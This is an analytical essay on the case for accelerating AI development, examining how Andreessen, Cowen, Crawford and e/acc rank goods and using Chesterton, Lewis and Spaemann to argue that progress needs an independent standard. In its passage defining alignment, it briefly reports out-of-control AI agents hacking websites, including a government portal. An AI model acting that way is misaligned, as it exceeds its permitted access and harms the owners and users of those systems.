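# Arguments for accelerating AI development and their critics

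## What it means to argue for faster AI, and who does

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Since about 2022, a loose group of engineers, investors, economists and politicians has argued that people should develop it as fast as they can. They usually argue that technological progress makes life better, so each year of delay leaves people poorer or sicker than they had to be. Acceleration means deliberately speeding up AI progress or refusing measures that would slow it.

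The dispute began largely online and has since reached heads of government. By September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, were backing a coordinated slowdown for safety reasons. President Donald Trump rejected the idea. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies regard such worries as overblown or self-serving.

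### Four claims, only one of them about speed

People who argue for faster AI tend to run four claims together:

1. Technology has been good for people so far.
2. More technology will be good for them.
3. AI in particular will be good for them.
4. AI should come sooner.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) credits technology with electric light and vaccines, calls it the only perpetual source of growth, describes AI as a universal problem solver, and declares that any slowing of AI will cost lives. Only the last of these four claims is a call for acceleration, and a reader who agrees about vaccines can reach it without noticing that the subject has changed.

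Technology's past benefits do not guarantee future ones. The essay *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* accepts much of the manifesto but argues that technology has grown so powerful over the last century that straightforward optimism about it is out of date. A verdict on technology in general also may not apply to AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that AI can make decisions and speed up its own development, which no earlier technology could do. If that difference matters, the history of vaccines and electric light is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

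People who believe AI will do good can also disagree about when it should arrive. The company leaders who want a slowdown presumably expect their products to do good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, interprets even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as wanting advanced AI built eventually, after a very long delay, although their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on it. And someone who expects AI to do harm could still want it sooner, because they think a rival will build it anyway and the rival's version would be worse.

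Anyone who argues for building AI sooner has to say sooner than what. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months; The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* puts the initial signatories at over a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date. Others want compulsory testing without a halt, and some would keep the present pace. Much of the public argument consists of people refuting proposals their opponents did not make. For example, showing that never building advanced AI would be a disaster does not rebut the case for a six-month pause, nor does showing that six months would achieve little rebut the case for compulsory testing.

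### The argument as premises

The philosopher John Danaher supplied much of the structure of techno-optimism in a 2022 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, which Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist* summarises. Techno-optimism is the view that technology does, or can be made to, bring more good than bad. According to Danaher, an optimist thinks the good outweighs the bad by a considerable margin, tends to think things are improving, and has to believe that people can measure the good well enough to track it. To justify the view, the optimist establishes which things are valuable (such as longer lives or more disposable income), determines whether technology provides them, and then weighs the gains against the losses. Danaher concedes that the choice of values is contestable, since people have different ideas of a good life.

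He also answers two objections. The first is that people get used to each improvement, so technology never leaves them better off. Danaher replies that some benefits last even after people get used to them, such as longer lives, less absolute poverty and fewer life-threatening illnesses. The second is that growth uses up finite resources. He replies that technology becomes less wasteful as it matures. For example, a drinks can took 85 grams of aluminium in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. The first reply seems stronger, because even with lighter cans the world could use more metal in total if people buy enough drinks.

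Danaher ends with what he calls modest techno-optimism, the view that people have the power to create institutions that generate and select the right technologies, and that using this power cautiously makes a good outcome more likely. Someone could accept this view and still sign the 2023 pause letter. The case for acceleration needs a further premise about pace, and with that added, the argument runs as follows.

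1. Factual premise: faster AI development would have certain effects, good and bad, each with some probability.
2. Evaluative premise: there is a ranking standard, meaning a measure by which one outcome counts as better than another, and by that standard those effects are good on balance.
3. Comparative premise: by the same standard, those effects are better than what would happen on a named slower course.
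4. Conclusion: AI should come sooner than it would on that slower course.

If the standard gives each possible outcome *o* a value V(*o*), and if it is right to weigh outcomes by how probable they are, the comparative premise becomes an inequality:

Σ P(*o* | fast) × V(*o*) > Σ P(*o* | slow) × V(*o*)

Each side is the sum of every outcome's value multiplied by its probability at that pace. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the conclusion, because the values, unlike the probabilities, are not matters of fact or forecast. Writing V(*o*) as a single number also assumes that a longer life and a lost livelihood can be measured on one scale, which some philosophers deny.

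Suppose faster AI development produces a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2032 and puts a million people out of work in the process. Whether both would happen is a factual question, while how many lost livelihoods a cure is worth is a value judgment. Now suppose slower development would have produced the same cure in 2034, with time to retrain most of the workers. The benefit of speed is then two years of earlier treatment, not the cure itself. Advocates of acceleration often count the whole benefit of a technology as the benefit of having it sooner, which is right only if the alternative is never having it.

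Observation can support the factual premise up to a point. Historians can show what earlier technologies did, economists can measure how AI tools affect output and wages, and hospitals can compare an AI diagnosis with a doctor's. But claims about systems ten or twenty years away rest on models and forecasts. Freethink similarly argues that disputes over what technology has done are mostly resolvable, while facts about its future are much harder to argue from.

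Measurement cannot establish the evaluative premise. A survey finding that people value long lives above high incomes would not show that they are right to. But philosophers can work out what a standard implies. If energy use were the measure of progress, a wasteful civilisation would rank above a frugal one whose members lived equally well, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to look for another measure.

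The comparative premise is harder still, because at least one of the two courses will never happen and so can't be observed. Past delays, such as research moratoria or late drug approvals, offer some guidance, as do estimates of how much safety researchers would learn in the extra time. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Cowen (2023) states the premise more openly than most. He argues that most living Americans grew up in a calm period, with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical technological change, and that this period is ending whatever anyone does. In his view "ongoing stasis" is not an option, so the choice is between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval that may bring nothing in return.

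This argument has force against anyone who hopes the world will stand still, but much less against a six-month pause or a testing rule, since neither depends on that hope. Cowen also sets aside detailed predictions of catastrophe on the grounds that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of so radical a technology, just as people at the beginning of the printing press couldn't foresee what it would bring. But his own expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is a prediction of the same kind, so if radical agnosticism is right, it weakens that expectation too.

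### Terms the dispute turns on

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Bostrom suggests, for example, that such a system might work out how to regrow the neurons that a patient has lost to Alzheimer's disease. Politicians have lately used the word more loosely. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the US administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, which presumably includes today's chatbots.

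Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Hürriyet Daily News describes a failure in which out-of-control AI agents (programs that carry out real tasks online) from OpenAI hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Researchers worry about what would happen if a system far more capable than its supervisors failed in a similar way.

Extinction risk is the probability that a technology, here AI, kills everyone. A 10 per cent extinction risk is a one in ten chance that humanity has no more descendants. This is different from losing a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could then rebuild and have descendants.

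How much that difference matters depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. If AI were delayed fifty years to make it much safer, a woman of seventy would die before any medicine it made possible reached her, and on this view millions of losses like hers weigh heavily against waiting. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice, such as a child who might be born in 2300. That child will never live if AI kills everyone in 2040, so a long delay can be justified even if many people alive today die because of it.

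### Who argues for speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that treats faster AI and greater energy use as moral goals. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, and *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has championed research into AI risk. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) bases its case on physics and evolution, and one of its goals is to help an adaptive process along "rather than attempt to decelerate it". The founders do not say that safety is worthless, and *The New Atlantis* quotes bayeslord calling work on reliability valuable. It presents the pair as objecting to fear as the main guide for innovation.

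Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his manifesto on 16 October 2023. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and relies on free markets to direct it.

Advocates of economic growth reached similar conclusions through calmer arguments. Cowen warned in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the American economy had begun to plateau, and in 2019 he and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field to study the causes of progress. Cowen's essay on AI followed in 2023. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, is more explicit about values. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he holds that science, technology and industry are good "not in themselves" but because they promote human well-being. Crawford finished serialising the book in 2025, and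 MIT Press is to publish a revised version. The book defends material progress as a whole, and a reader could accept that defence without concluding that AI should come sooner.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make AI risk a serious subject, is hard to classify. In a 2003 paper he showed that, from an impersonal standpoint, even very long delays to technology could be worth accepting if they lowered the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper takes a person-affecting standpoint and finds that fairly high risks are often worth running for the sake of people now alive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper "so we should go for it" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). The paper is more guarded than that. On many of its assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also warns in a preface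 that the paper omits important factors that affect the best timing overall.

The US administration has opposed most brakes on AI since Trump returned to office in January 2025. In September 2026 he answered calls for guardrails by saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". He then rejected any "robust" regulation, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, or any "globalist" regulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The difference is large, because only the first position would rule out strict American rules. His government does not support faster AI everywhere. Business Standard also reports a new rule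 requiring data centre operators in five countries to get a US licence before they export advanced AI chips, meant to keep American-designed computing power from China.

### Who argues against it

AI safety researchers agree with the optimists on more than their dispute suggests. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of rival pictures of AI, finds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats technology as capable of both great progress and existential destruction. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is one of the oldest AI safety organisations and turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely an unaligned superintelligence is to kill everyone, and whether extra time would lower the odds. The disagreement need not involve future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, counts his own chances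 of reaching 65 among the things at stake. He calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and includes Bostrom's 2026 paper in that judgement.

Critics of corporate power ask who chooses what to build. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, and *The Stories We Govern By* reports its position that technology is never politically neutral and that declining to build something can be a valid, even necessary, act. Most arguments about pace leave out that option because they assume that the same AI will be built and only the timing can change. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* objects less to e/acc's faith in technology than to its faith in markets to steer it. A person can believe that AI could cure neglected diseases but doubt that firms competing for profit will use it for that.

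Religious and philosophical critics of the idea of progress challenge the evaluative premise. They argue that progress means getting nearer to a goal, and that reporting only its speed doesn't identify the goal. Crawford names human flourishing as the goal, but believers and philosophers have long disagreed about what flourishing is, and many deny that more wealth or more power over nature brings it closer. Andreessen's manifesto nonetheless opens with an epigraph from one such critic, the Catholic novelist Walker Percy, who complains that for all his scientific and technological advances man has "not the faintest idea of who he is".

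## The texts: which goods accelerationists value and how they rank them

The argument for faster AI requires a standard for ranking goods, and most of the standards in circulation come from Andreessen's manifesto, Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Crawford's *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* and the founding notes of e/acc. The authors all want progress, but their reasons differ, which affects how each would have to judge a particular use of AI.

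An author can value something, such as growth, as an end, which is good whatever it leads to, or as a means, which is good only while it delivers something else. Someone who values growth as a means has a reason to stop pursuing it when it no longer helps. It also matters how an author ranks two goods when they conflict, because a standard that works only when all goods arrive together doesn't settle the hard choices.

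### Andreessen: growth and its companions

Andreessen writes that growth is progress, and shortly afterwards that everything good is "downstream of growth". The first claim makes a richer society better by definition, while the second makes growth a means to good things, so someone could in principle find a case where growth occurred without them. Andreessen seems to rely on the second claim, since he lists what growth leads to, including knowledge and well-being, but he describes no case of growth without the good things.

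He values markets partly because buyer and seller both gain from any voluntary exchange. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of the value it produces, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. Economists usually measure this kind of value by what buyers would be willing to pay. That gives more weight to people with more money, because a mother living on two dollars a day can't pay much for a vaccine even if her child badly needs it.

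He thinks intelligence and energy are the two resources that drive growth. He says intelligence "makes everything better", so it is a means to everything else. Energy sounds more like an end ("Energy is life"), though he also defends it as the way for more people to live better lives. He wants to raise everyone to the energy consumption of rich countries and then multiply that by a thousand.

Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices, because a lower price has the same effect on a buyer as a raise. But wages are also prices, so if AI makes translation nearly free, readers gain while translators lose their income. Andreessen answers that productivity pushes wages up, and that free markets guarantee high employment because even someone who is best at everything does better by buying most things from others. Those are factual claims about the economy, and if they don't hold for AI, falling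 prices will measure abundance for only some people.

He then gives a long list of technological values. It begins with ambition, aggression, persistence and relentlessness, which he sums up as strength, and also includes merit, courage, pride, free inquiry, agency, risk, competition and truth. He ranks rich above poor, cheap above expensive and abundant above scarce, but few people would dispute those rankings. He doesn't say whether competition or truth should take priority when a company can beat its rivals by misleading its customers.

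One item on the list does rank contested goods. Andreessen believes that building something new, or belonging to a team, is more fulfilling than wealth or fame, and he endorses the Greek idea of flourishing through excellence. By that standard, a craftsman absorbed in his work and living on a modest income may be better off than an idle heir, a difference that income growth doesn't measure.

Near the end he gives another reason for focusing on material things, which is to open up "how we may choose to live", including in religion and politics. This makes growth a means to a wider range of choice. Range of choice is probably the most attractive standard in the manifesto, since people with very different ideas of a good life could share it. It also produces the one conflict he openly concedes. He accepts that machines remove choices by making decisions for us, but says that the freedom abundance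 brings "more than offset[s]" the loss. He offers no way to compare the two, although the loss can be tiny, as when a driver lets software pick the route, or serious, as when software refuses someone a mortgage and there is no one to appeal to.

Elsewhere he mostly denies that the goods he values conflict. He sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, and no inherent conflict between markets and nature. On nature, he correctly points out that US carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. But the US population has roughly tripled since then, so total emissions, which determine the effect on the atmosphere, are much higher.

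### Struggle, comfort and utopia

Andreessen borrows from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet whose 1909 manifesto founded Futurism, an artistic movement that celebrated speed, machines and war. Marinetti wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces. Andreessen replaces poetry with technology, keeps the line "Beauty exists only in struggle", and lists Marinetti among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Marinetti later helped write the Fascist manifesto of 1919, though borrowing from him doesn't make Andreessen a fascist. Marinetti valued struggle for its own sake, which is hard to reconcile with abundance, Andreessen's standard for ranking goods. Anyone who believed the line about beauty literally would have reason to fear a world in which technology had removed most struggles.

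Andreessen also quotes at length from Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. The passage describes the Last Man, a comfortable, cautious creature who claims to have discovered happiness and no longer wants anything difficult. Andreessen says he and his allies refuse to become like this. Yet he also wants every physical good to become as cheap as a pencil, and that abundance seems well suited to the Last Man's way of life.

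He could reply that cheap goods free people for harder and better things. This would fit his attack on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals" when man was meant to be useful and proud. So he ranks productive pride above comfort. This is a substantive view of the good life, and it undercuts his promise that abundance leaves each person to choose how to live. By his standard, someone who used her new freedom to work as little as possible would have chosen badly.

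Andreessen also denies being a utopian. He subscribes to what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which he explains as taking people as they are and testing ideas empirically. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejects both this and his claim that his philosophy isn't political. Meyer is surely right about the politics, since Andreessen takes sides on welfare, planning and American power. The denial of utopianism holds in the sense that Andreessen draws up no plan for a perfect society. But he also believes that technology can solve every material problem, and he wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". Those expectations are utopian, and they help explain why he says so little about trade-offs, since a person who expects plenty of everything has less need to decide what to give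 up.

### Cowen: growth within the limits of rights

Most policies make some people better off and others worse off, and Cowen, unlike Andreessen, starts from the problem of how to add up these gains and losses. In his summary of the book for Cato Unbound (2019), he looks for a case where adding up is easy. He argues that life in a much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone, as it is in Denmark compared with Burkina Faso, or in Denmark today compared with Denmark in 1930. If the much wealthier society is better, he reasons, so are the choices that lead to it, and those are the choices that raise sustainable growth.

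Tyler Cowen argues that society should grow a quantity he calls Wealth Plus. Schwarz (2019) quotes his definition, "the total amount of value produced over a certain time period", which covers leisure, household production and environmental amenities as well as what GDP usually counts. Because leisure is included, a country that worked shorter hours for slightly less pay could have a lower GDP and a higher Wealth Plus. A review from the Cato Institute points out that this is a measure of income, because it counts what a society produces in a period and not what it owns.

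The case for growth then rests on compounding. If income starts at *Y* and grows at a rate *g* for *t* years, it ends at *Y* × (1 + *g*)^*t*. Starting from 100:

- after 100 years at 1 per cent, income is 1.01^100 × 100, or about 270;
- after 100 years at 2 per cent, it is 1.02^100 × 100, or about 725.

The second society is about 2.7 times as rich. After ten years it would have been only 10 per cent richer, which is why small differences in growth are easy to ignore. Cowen calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standard of Mexico. He also notes that with two extra points of growth, income after 55.5 years would be three times what it would otherwise have been.

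The argument also assumes that benefits don't lose moral importance because they are far away in time. If we discounted well-being at 3 per cent a year, a benefit a century away would count for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today, and compounding would matter much less. Cowen thinks the discount rate needn't be exactly zero, as long as the chance of a much better and sustainable future carries decisive weight in present choices.

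The 2.7 figure is easy to misuse in an argument about pace. Suppose AI would permanently raise growth from 1 to 2 per cent. People a century from now would be 2.7 times as rich as if AI never came, but only about 1 per cent richer than if it came a year later, because the delay loses only one year of the extra growth. That 1 per cent adds up to a lot of money over centuries, but it is a much weaker reason for haste. Cowen also specifies that growth should be *sustainable*, and he wants to protect the stability of civilisation. His summary ends with "full steam ahead", but given those commitments, he can't mean speed at any risk.

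Cowen holds that absolute human rights take priority over growth when the two conflict, which is the clearest rule for resolving a conflict in any of the four texts. However, he doesn't set out which rights are absolute, and he describes the idea as a kind of placeholder in his argument. His theory therefore leaves open whether a novelist has an absolute right that would prevent an AI company from training its model on her work without her permission.

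Conflicts between goods within Wealth Plus are harder to resolve. A reviewer at the blog Saverocity objects that the result depends entirely on how each good is weighted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 35 years a country's output of goods rises from 100 to 200 while its environmental amenities fall from 100 to 50. Wealth Plus rises to 170 if goods get 80 per cent of the weight, but falls to 80 if the environment does. The reviewer complains that Cowen has only moved the moral argument from which policies are right to which way of calculating Wealth Plus is right. A review in Comment makes the related point that the concept keeps changing as Cowen adds attributes to it.

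Cowen replies that he needs no exact weights to compare Denmark with Burkina Faso, because Denmark is ahead on nearly everything that anyone would include. The Cato Institute review describes his rule similarly, as choosing the growth path that is consistently higher. This works well for large gaps between familiar kinds of societies. But Denmark's wealth came with widespread employment and a state that depended on its citizens' work. If AI brought growth without those, the comparison would no longer show that the richer society is better for virtually everyone.

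Cowen treats growth as a means, though an unusually dependable one. Econlib describes his values as mostly utilitarian with certain basic rights added, and lists the link between wealth and happiness first among his premises. Cowen puts less weight on happiness than this description suggests. He thinks a utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more wealth beyond a threshold of comfort, while a pluralist, who also values things like creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces, has very strong ones. He acknowledges two weak points in his position. Progress may tend to reverse, leaving no lasting benefits to compound. His standard also gives little guidance on weighing human interests against those of animals, including those in factory farms.

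### Crawford: flourishing and agency

Crawford values science and industry only as means to human well-being. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, he takes his account of well-being from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who defines humanism as the goal of maximising human flourishing and lists "life, health, happiness, freedom, knowledge, love, richness of experience". The list does not include growth or energy. Crawford adds agency, which the podcast episode *Jason Crawford on how technology expands human choice and control* explains as the ability to choose our destiny instead of being subject to the whims of nature.

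Pinker's definition is the most explicit statement of ends in the four texts, but it doesn't say how to trade one end for another. Nobody can maximise all seven at once if more of one sometimes means less of another. One could maximise a weighted sum of them, but the definition gives no weights. Crawford might leave the weights to individuals, since he rejects technocracy, or rule by a technical elite. That works when a person is choosing between her own health and her own freedom, but not for the pace of AI, because people can't each choose their own.

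Crawford's *How technocracy made us doubt progress* calls it a grave mistake to have assumed that social progress would move almost in lockstep with material progress. His example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who wrote in 1794 that nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue by an unbreakable chain. Condorcet was hiding at the time from a revolutionary government that wanted to execute him, and he soon died in jail. The world wars showed on a larger scale that social progress does not always follow material progress. Crawford's institute still sums up techno-humanism as the view that material progress leads to human progress, which is consistent with his criticism only if "leads to" means a strong tendency. A reader who accepts that has reason to ask whether each new technology follows the tendency.

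### e/acc: energy and the Kardashev scale

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the British philosopher Nick Land. Land's *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes a feedback circuit in which commerce and industry excite each other in a runaway process. That description doesn't imply that the process is good for people, so Andreessen assures readers that the machine "works for us". The founders of e/acc, who also acknowledge Land, rely less on that assurance.

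Beff Jezos and bayeslord want a greater and smarter civilisation that extracts more and more free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and they ground this aim in a claim about thermodynamics. People in the movement often describe it as climbing the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations by how much power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation uses roughly the power available on its planet, Type II the output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned this into a continuous scale:

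*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

where *P* is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a *K* of about 0.73. Each tenfold increase adds 0.1, so reaching Type I (10¹⁶ watts) would take about 500 times present use.

Andreessen's energy plan would go further. Americans use about 10 kilowatts each, so eight billion people at a thousand times that level would use 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, a *K* of about 1.1. He also thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion before people settle other planets. At the same level of use, they would need 5 × 10¹⁷ watts, about three times all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and nearly all the energy they used would end up as heat. His goals for energy and population conflict on one planet, and he doesn't say which should take priority.

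Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, values the growth process itself. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says e/acc's "core thesis" is that this process "is good and we should keep it going". In the notes, he and bayeslord say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. So this is the only one of the four standards under which a future without humans could rank above one with them, provided the machines captured more energy. Verdon was still arguing for acceleration in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate with the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin.

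The notes are less clear about what the energy is for. Beff Jezos and bayeslord sometimes speak of converting energy into entropy (roughly, disorder) and sometimes of converting it into "utility". By the first measure, pure waste counts as progress. They could exclude waste by insisting on utility, but they explain utility mainly as whatever maintains and grows civilisation, which makes it circular to argue that growth is good because it produces utility.

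On conflicts between goods, Verdon told Fridman that he doesn't want to tell people how to live. He wants subcultures to compete, and thinks the best balance between order and disorder is somewhere in the middle. But calling the winners of that competition better assumes that winning is the standard for judging them.

Energy has served as a measure before. Crawford recounts that in the 1930s the American organisation Technocracy, Inc. wanted engineers to run the economy on the basis of energy instead of supply and demand. Its members wanted central control, which e/acc opposes, so sharing a measure evidently doesn't commit people to the same politics.

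### One example, ranked four ways

The example below uses three projects and invented figures. The first project is a profitable gambling app. The second is a cheap vaccine that its maker sells at cost in poor countries. The third is a data centre that uses a lot of power on computations nobody needs, for a government department that pays the bill and never looks at the results.

| Standard | Gambling app | Vaccine | Data centre | Order, best first |
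|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: addition to GDP in the first year | $500 million | $40 million | $250 million | App, data centre, vaccine |
| Lives saved per year | −50 | 20,000 | 0 | Vaccine, data centre, app |
| Energy used per year | 30 GWh | 10 GWh | 2,000 GWh | Data centre, app, vaccine |
| Range of choice: people offered an option they lacked | 5 million | 2 million | 0 | App, vaccine, data centre |

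The four rankings all differ, and each project comes last at least once. The data centre does surprisingly well on income because national accountants generally value government services at cost. The app has a negative figure for lives because some of the users who lose the most kill themselves.

Cowen would object to judging income by a single year, and a longer view changes the result. If each of the 20,000 survivors produces $2,000 a year as an adult, one year's vaccinations eventually add $40 million a year. After about thirty years, when twelve years' worth of survivors are working, the vaccine adds $520 million a year and overtakes the app.

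The ranking by range of choice depends just as much on how we count. The app comes first if we count people, but the vaccine comes first by a wide margin if we weigh choices by their importance. A child who survives gains nearly every choice she will ever make, while a gambler who loses his savings is left with fewer options.

Taken literally, the energy standard ranks the useless data centre first. Verdon could avoid this result by appealing to utility, but his remarks on charity suggest an odd order for the other two. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Beff Jezos calls donating to charity a waste, because a charity isn't a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". He similarly told Fridman that a nonprofit can't continue its work once the money runs out. That is a fair worry about durability, but as a ranking it would put the growing app above a vaccine that a charity gave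 away.

Andreessen praises vaccines and would presumably choose a vaccine over a gambling app. His account of markets doesn't explain that preference, since the app also has a willing buyer and seller. He would have to appeal to flourishing through excellence, but he doesn't say that it overrides what people choose to buy.

Crawford can settle this case more easily. His list includes life and health, and any reasonable weighting would put 20,000 lives above a new pastime, so his standard can decide a lopsided case like this without exact weights. But life and freedom, which are both on his list, would conflict if developing the vaccine required giving an AI company compulsory access to everyone's medical records. Cowen would at least ask whether one of his absolute rights protects the records, but he hasn't said what those rights are.

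## Whether progress needs a standard of better and worse

An accelerationist who doesn't want to choose between income, lives, energy and range of choice could say that progress itself is the standard. On this view, progress is good, so faster progress is better, and nobody has to settle a theory of value first. Writers objected to this kind of reasoning long before computers existed.

In *Heretics* (1905), the English journalist and novelist G. K. Chesterton tells a story about a crowd that wants to pull down a lamp-post. A monk suggests that they first consider the value of light, but they knock him down and pull down the lamp-post. They then discover that some of them wanted electric light, some wanted the iron, and some wanted darkness to commit crimes in, so they have to discuss the value of light after all, in the dark.

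Chesterton called progress "a comparative of which we have not settled the superlative", meaning that his contemporaries said "better" without agreeing on what would be best. They disagreed about whether there should be more law or less, and about whether to love everybody with Tolstoy or spare nobody with Nietzsche. People on opposite sides of those disputes can both call themselves progressive. Chesterton thought that people who share a moral doctrine can use the word properly, because they agree on which direction society should move.

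In "Evil and God" (The Spectator, 1941), C. S. Lewis made a related argument against emergent evolution, roughly the idea that the universe is itself developing into something divine. Lewis argued that things can improve only if there is a standard of good outside the process that is improving. Otherwise "better" just means "what we are becoming", and saying that we are becoming better is like congratulating yourself on reaching your destination when you have defined it as wherever you end up. Later in the essay he says that a teacher can correct a boy's sums only because both are doing the same arithmetic. People who argue about whether a change is an improvement similarly need a common standard.

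### The argument in steps

Chesterton's and Lewis's points combine into one argument.

1. To call a change progress is to say that things are better after it than before.
2. "Better" compares the two situations by some standard.
3. If the standard is whatever the process produces, every outcome counts as better, even one in which everyone is miserable. "Progress" then means only "change".
4. So the standard has to be independent of the process.
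5. Speeding up a process brings its results sooner, whatever they are.
6. So speed is worth having only if the results are better by the independent standard.

A little calculus makes the last two steps clearer. Let *x* be how far AI has advanced and *V* be how good the world is by some standard. Then

d*V*/d*t* = (d*V*/d*x*) × (d*x*/d*t*)

If *V* is how good the world is, the rate at which it improves is d*V*/d*x*, how much better each further advance in AI makes the world, multiplied by d*x*/d*t*, the pace of AI. If AI is making the world better or worse by 3 points a year, doubling the pace makes that 6 points in the same direction, as long as d*V*/d*x* stays the same. Engineers can estimate the pace, but they can't find out whether d*V*/d*x* is positive without a standard of better and worse. Pace can also affect d*V*/d*x*, since the same advance may do more harm if people have less time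 to prepare for it. Someone who thinks AI is improving the world can therefore still think it is advancing too fast.

If the argument is sound, the fact that something is progress isn't enough reason to speed it up, but this doesn't show that accelerating AI is a mistake. The argument doesn't count against someone like Crawford, who names human flourishing as his goal and can argue about whether AI serves it. It also applies to people who want AI to slow down, because slowness has no more value in itself than speed.

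Chesterton overstates his case when he says nobody can be progressive without a cast-iron code of morals. He also says, more reasonably, that we doubt progress to the degree that we doubt its direction. A doctor who is 95 per cent sure that health is what matters, and certain that a treatment restores it, can be 95 per cent sure that the treatment is progress. Doubt about the standard weakens the case for accelerating AI in proportion. People with different doctrines also agree about many particular cases. For example, followers of Tolstoy and Nietzsche would probably both prefer to have a tooth out under anaesthetic.

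Lewis wanted to show that the standard must be absolute and stand outside the whole cosmic process, which supported his case for God. The argument requires only a standard that is independent of AI development. People can judge AI by the number of children who die before they are five, for example, which is independent of AI development without being outside the universe. The standard can also be a human invention, like the metre, which people invented and can still use to measure mountains. Atheists can therefore accept all six steps. The argument is a bigger problem for Verdon, who says that the process of growth is good and should continue, because he needs something other than growth to show that it is good.

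### A house and a sonata

The German philosopher Robert Spaemann, quoted in Zimmerli's *Der Stellenwert des technischen Fortschritts aus philosophischer Sicht* (1990), held that people can speak of progress only if they assume a domain in which it happens, such as the building of a house, and a goal that lets them interpret changes in that domain as improvements. In his account, progress covers only the steps before the goal, since nobody describes finishing the house as progress with the house. Zimmerli points out that in German an illness can make rapid progress just as a promising child can, so calling a change progress doesn't by itself mean that the change is good.

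Spaemann's examples of progress include building a house and learning a Beethoven piano sonata, as The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* (2024) explains. If the roofers never come and the house stays uninhabitable, putting up the walls wasn't progress. But a pianist who never masters the sonata has still made progress, because playing the piano is worth doing for itself and she now does it better. The essay calls the first kind of progress extrinsic and the second intrinsic. Anyone who knows the plans can check whether a house is nearer completion, but deciding whether a pianist has matured takes judgment.

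The essay concludes that Andreessen treats building as its own purpose, much like playing a sonata. He talks about solving problems, and he and his allies measure success in things like wages and energy costs, but the essay finds no clear answer to what the building is for. Andreessen says that technology's ultimate mission is to advance life on Earth and in the stars, without saying what life should advance towards. He also wants people to transform themselves into the kind of people who can advance technology. Chesterton compared this sort of answer to that of a man who says a hammer is for making hammers, and says the same again when asked what those hammers are for.

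An essay in The New Atlantis illustrates the dispute with Bernard Moitessier, a French sailor who in 1968 entered a solo race around the world that was due to end in Plymouth. He had a good chance of winning but decided he wanted peace with himself more than victory, and sailed on to Tahiti. The essay compares techno-optimists to a Moitessier who races for Plymouth without telling anyone where it is or why he is going. It criticises the English writer Paul Kingsnorth nearly as strongly. Kingsnorth has declared himself "against progress" and wants a return to pre-industrial communities. The essay likens him to the Moitessier who hoped to escape civilisation in Tahiti but found a five-lane highway under construction near the harbour.

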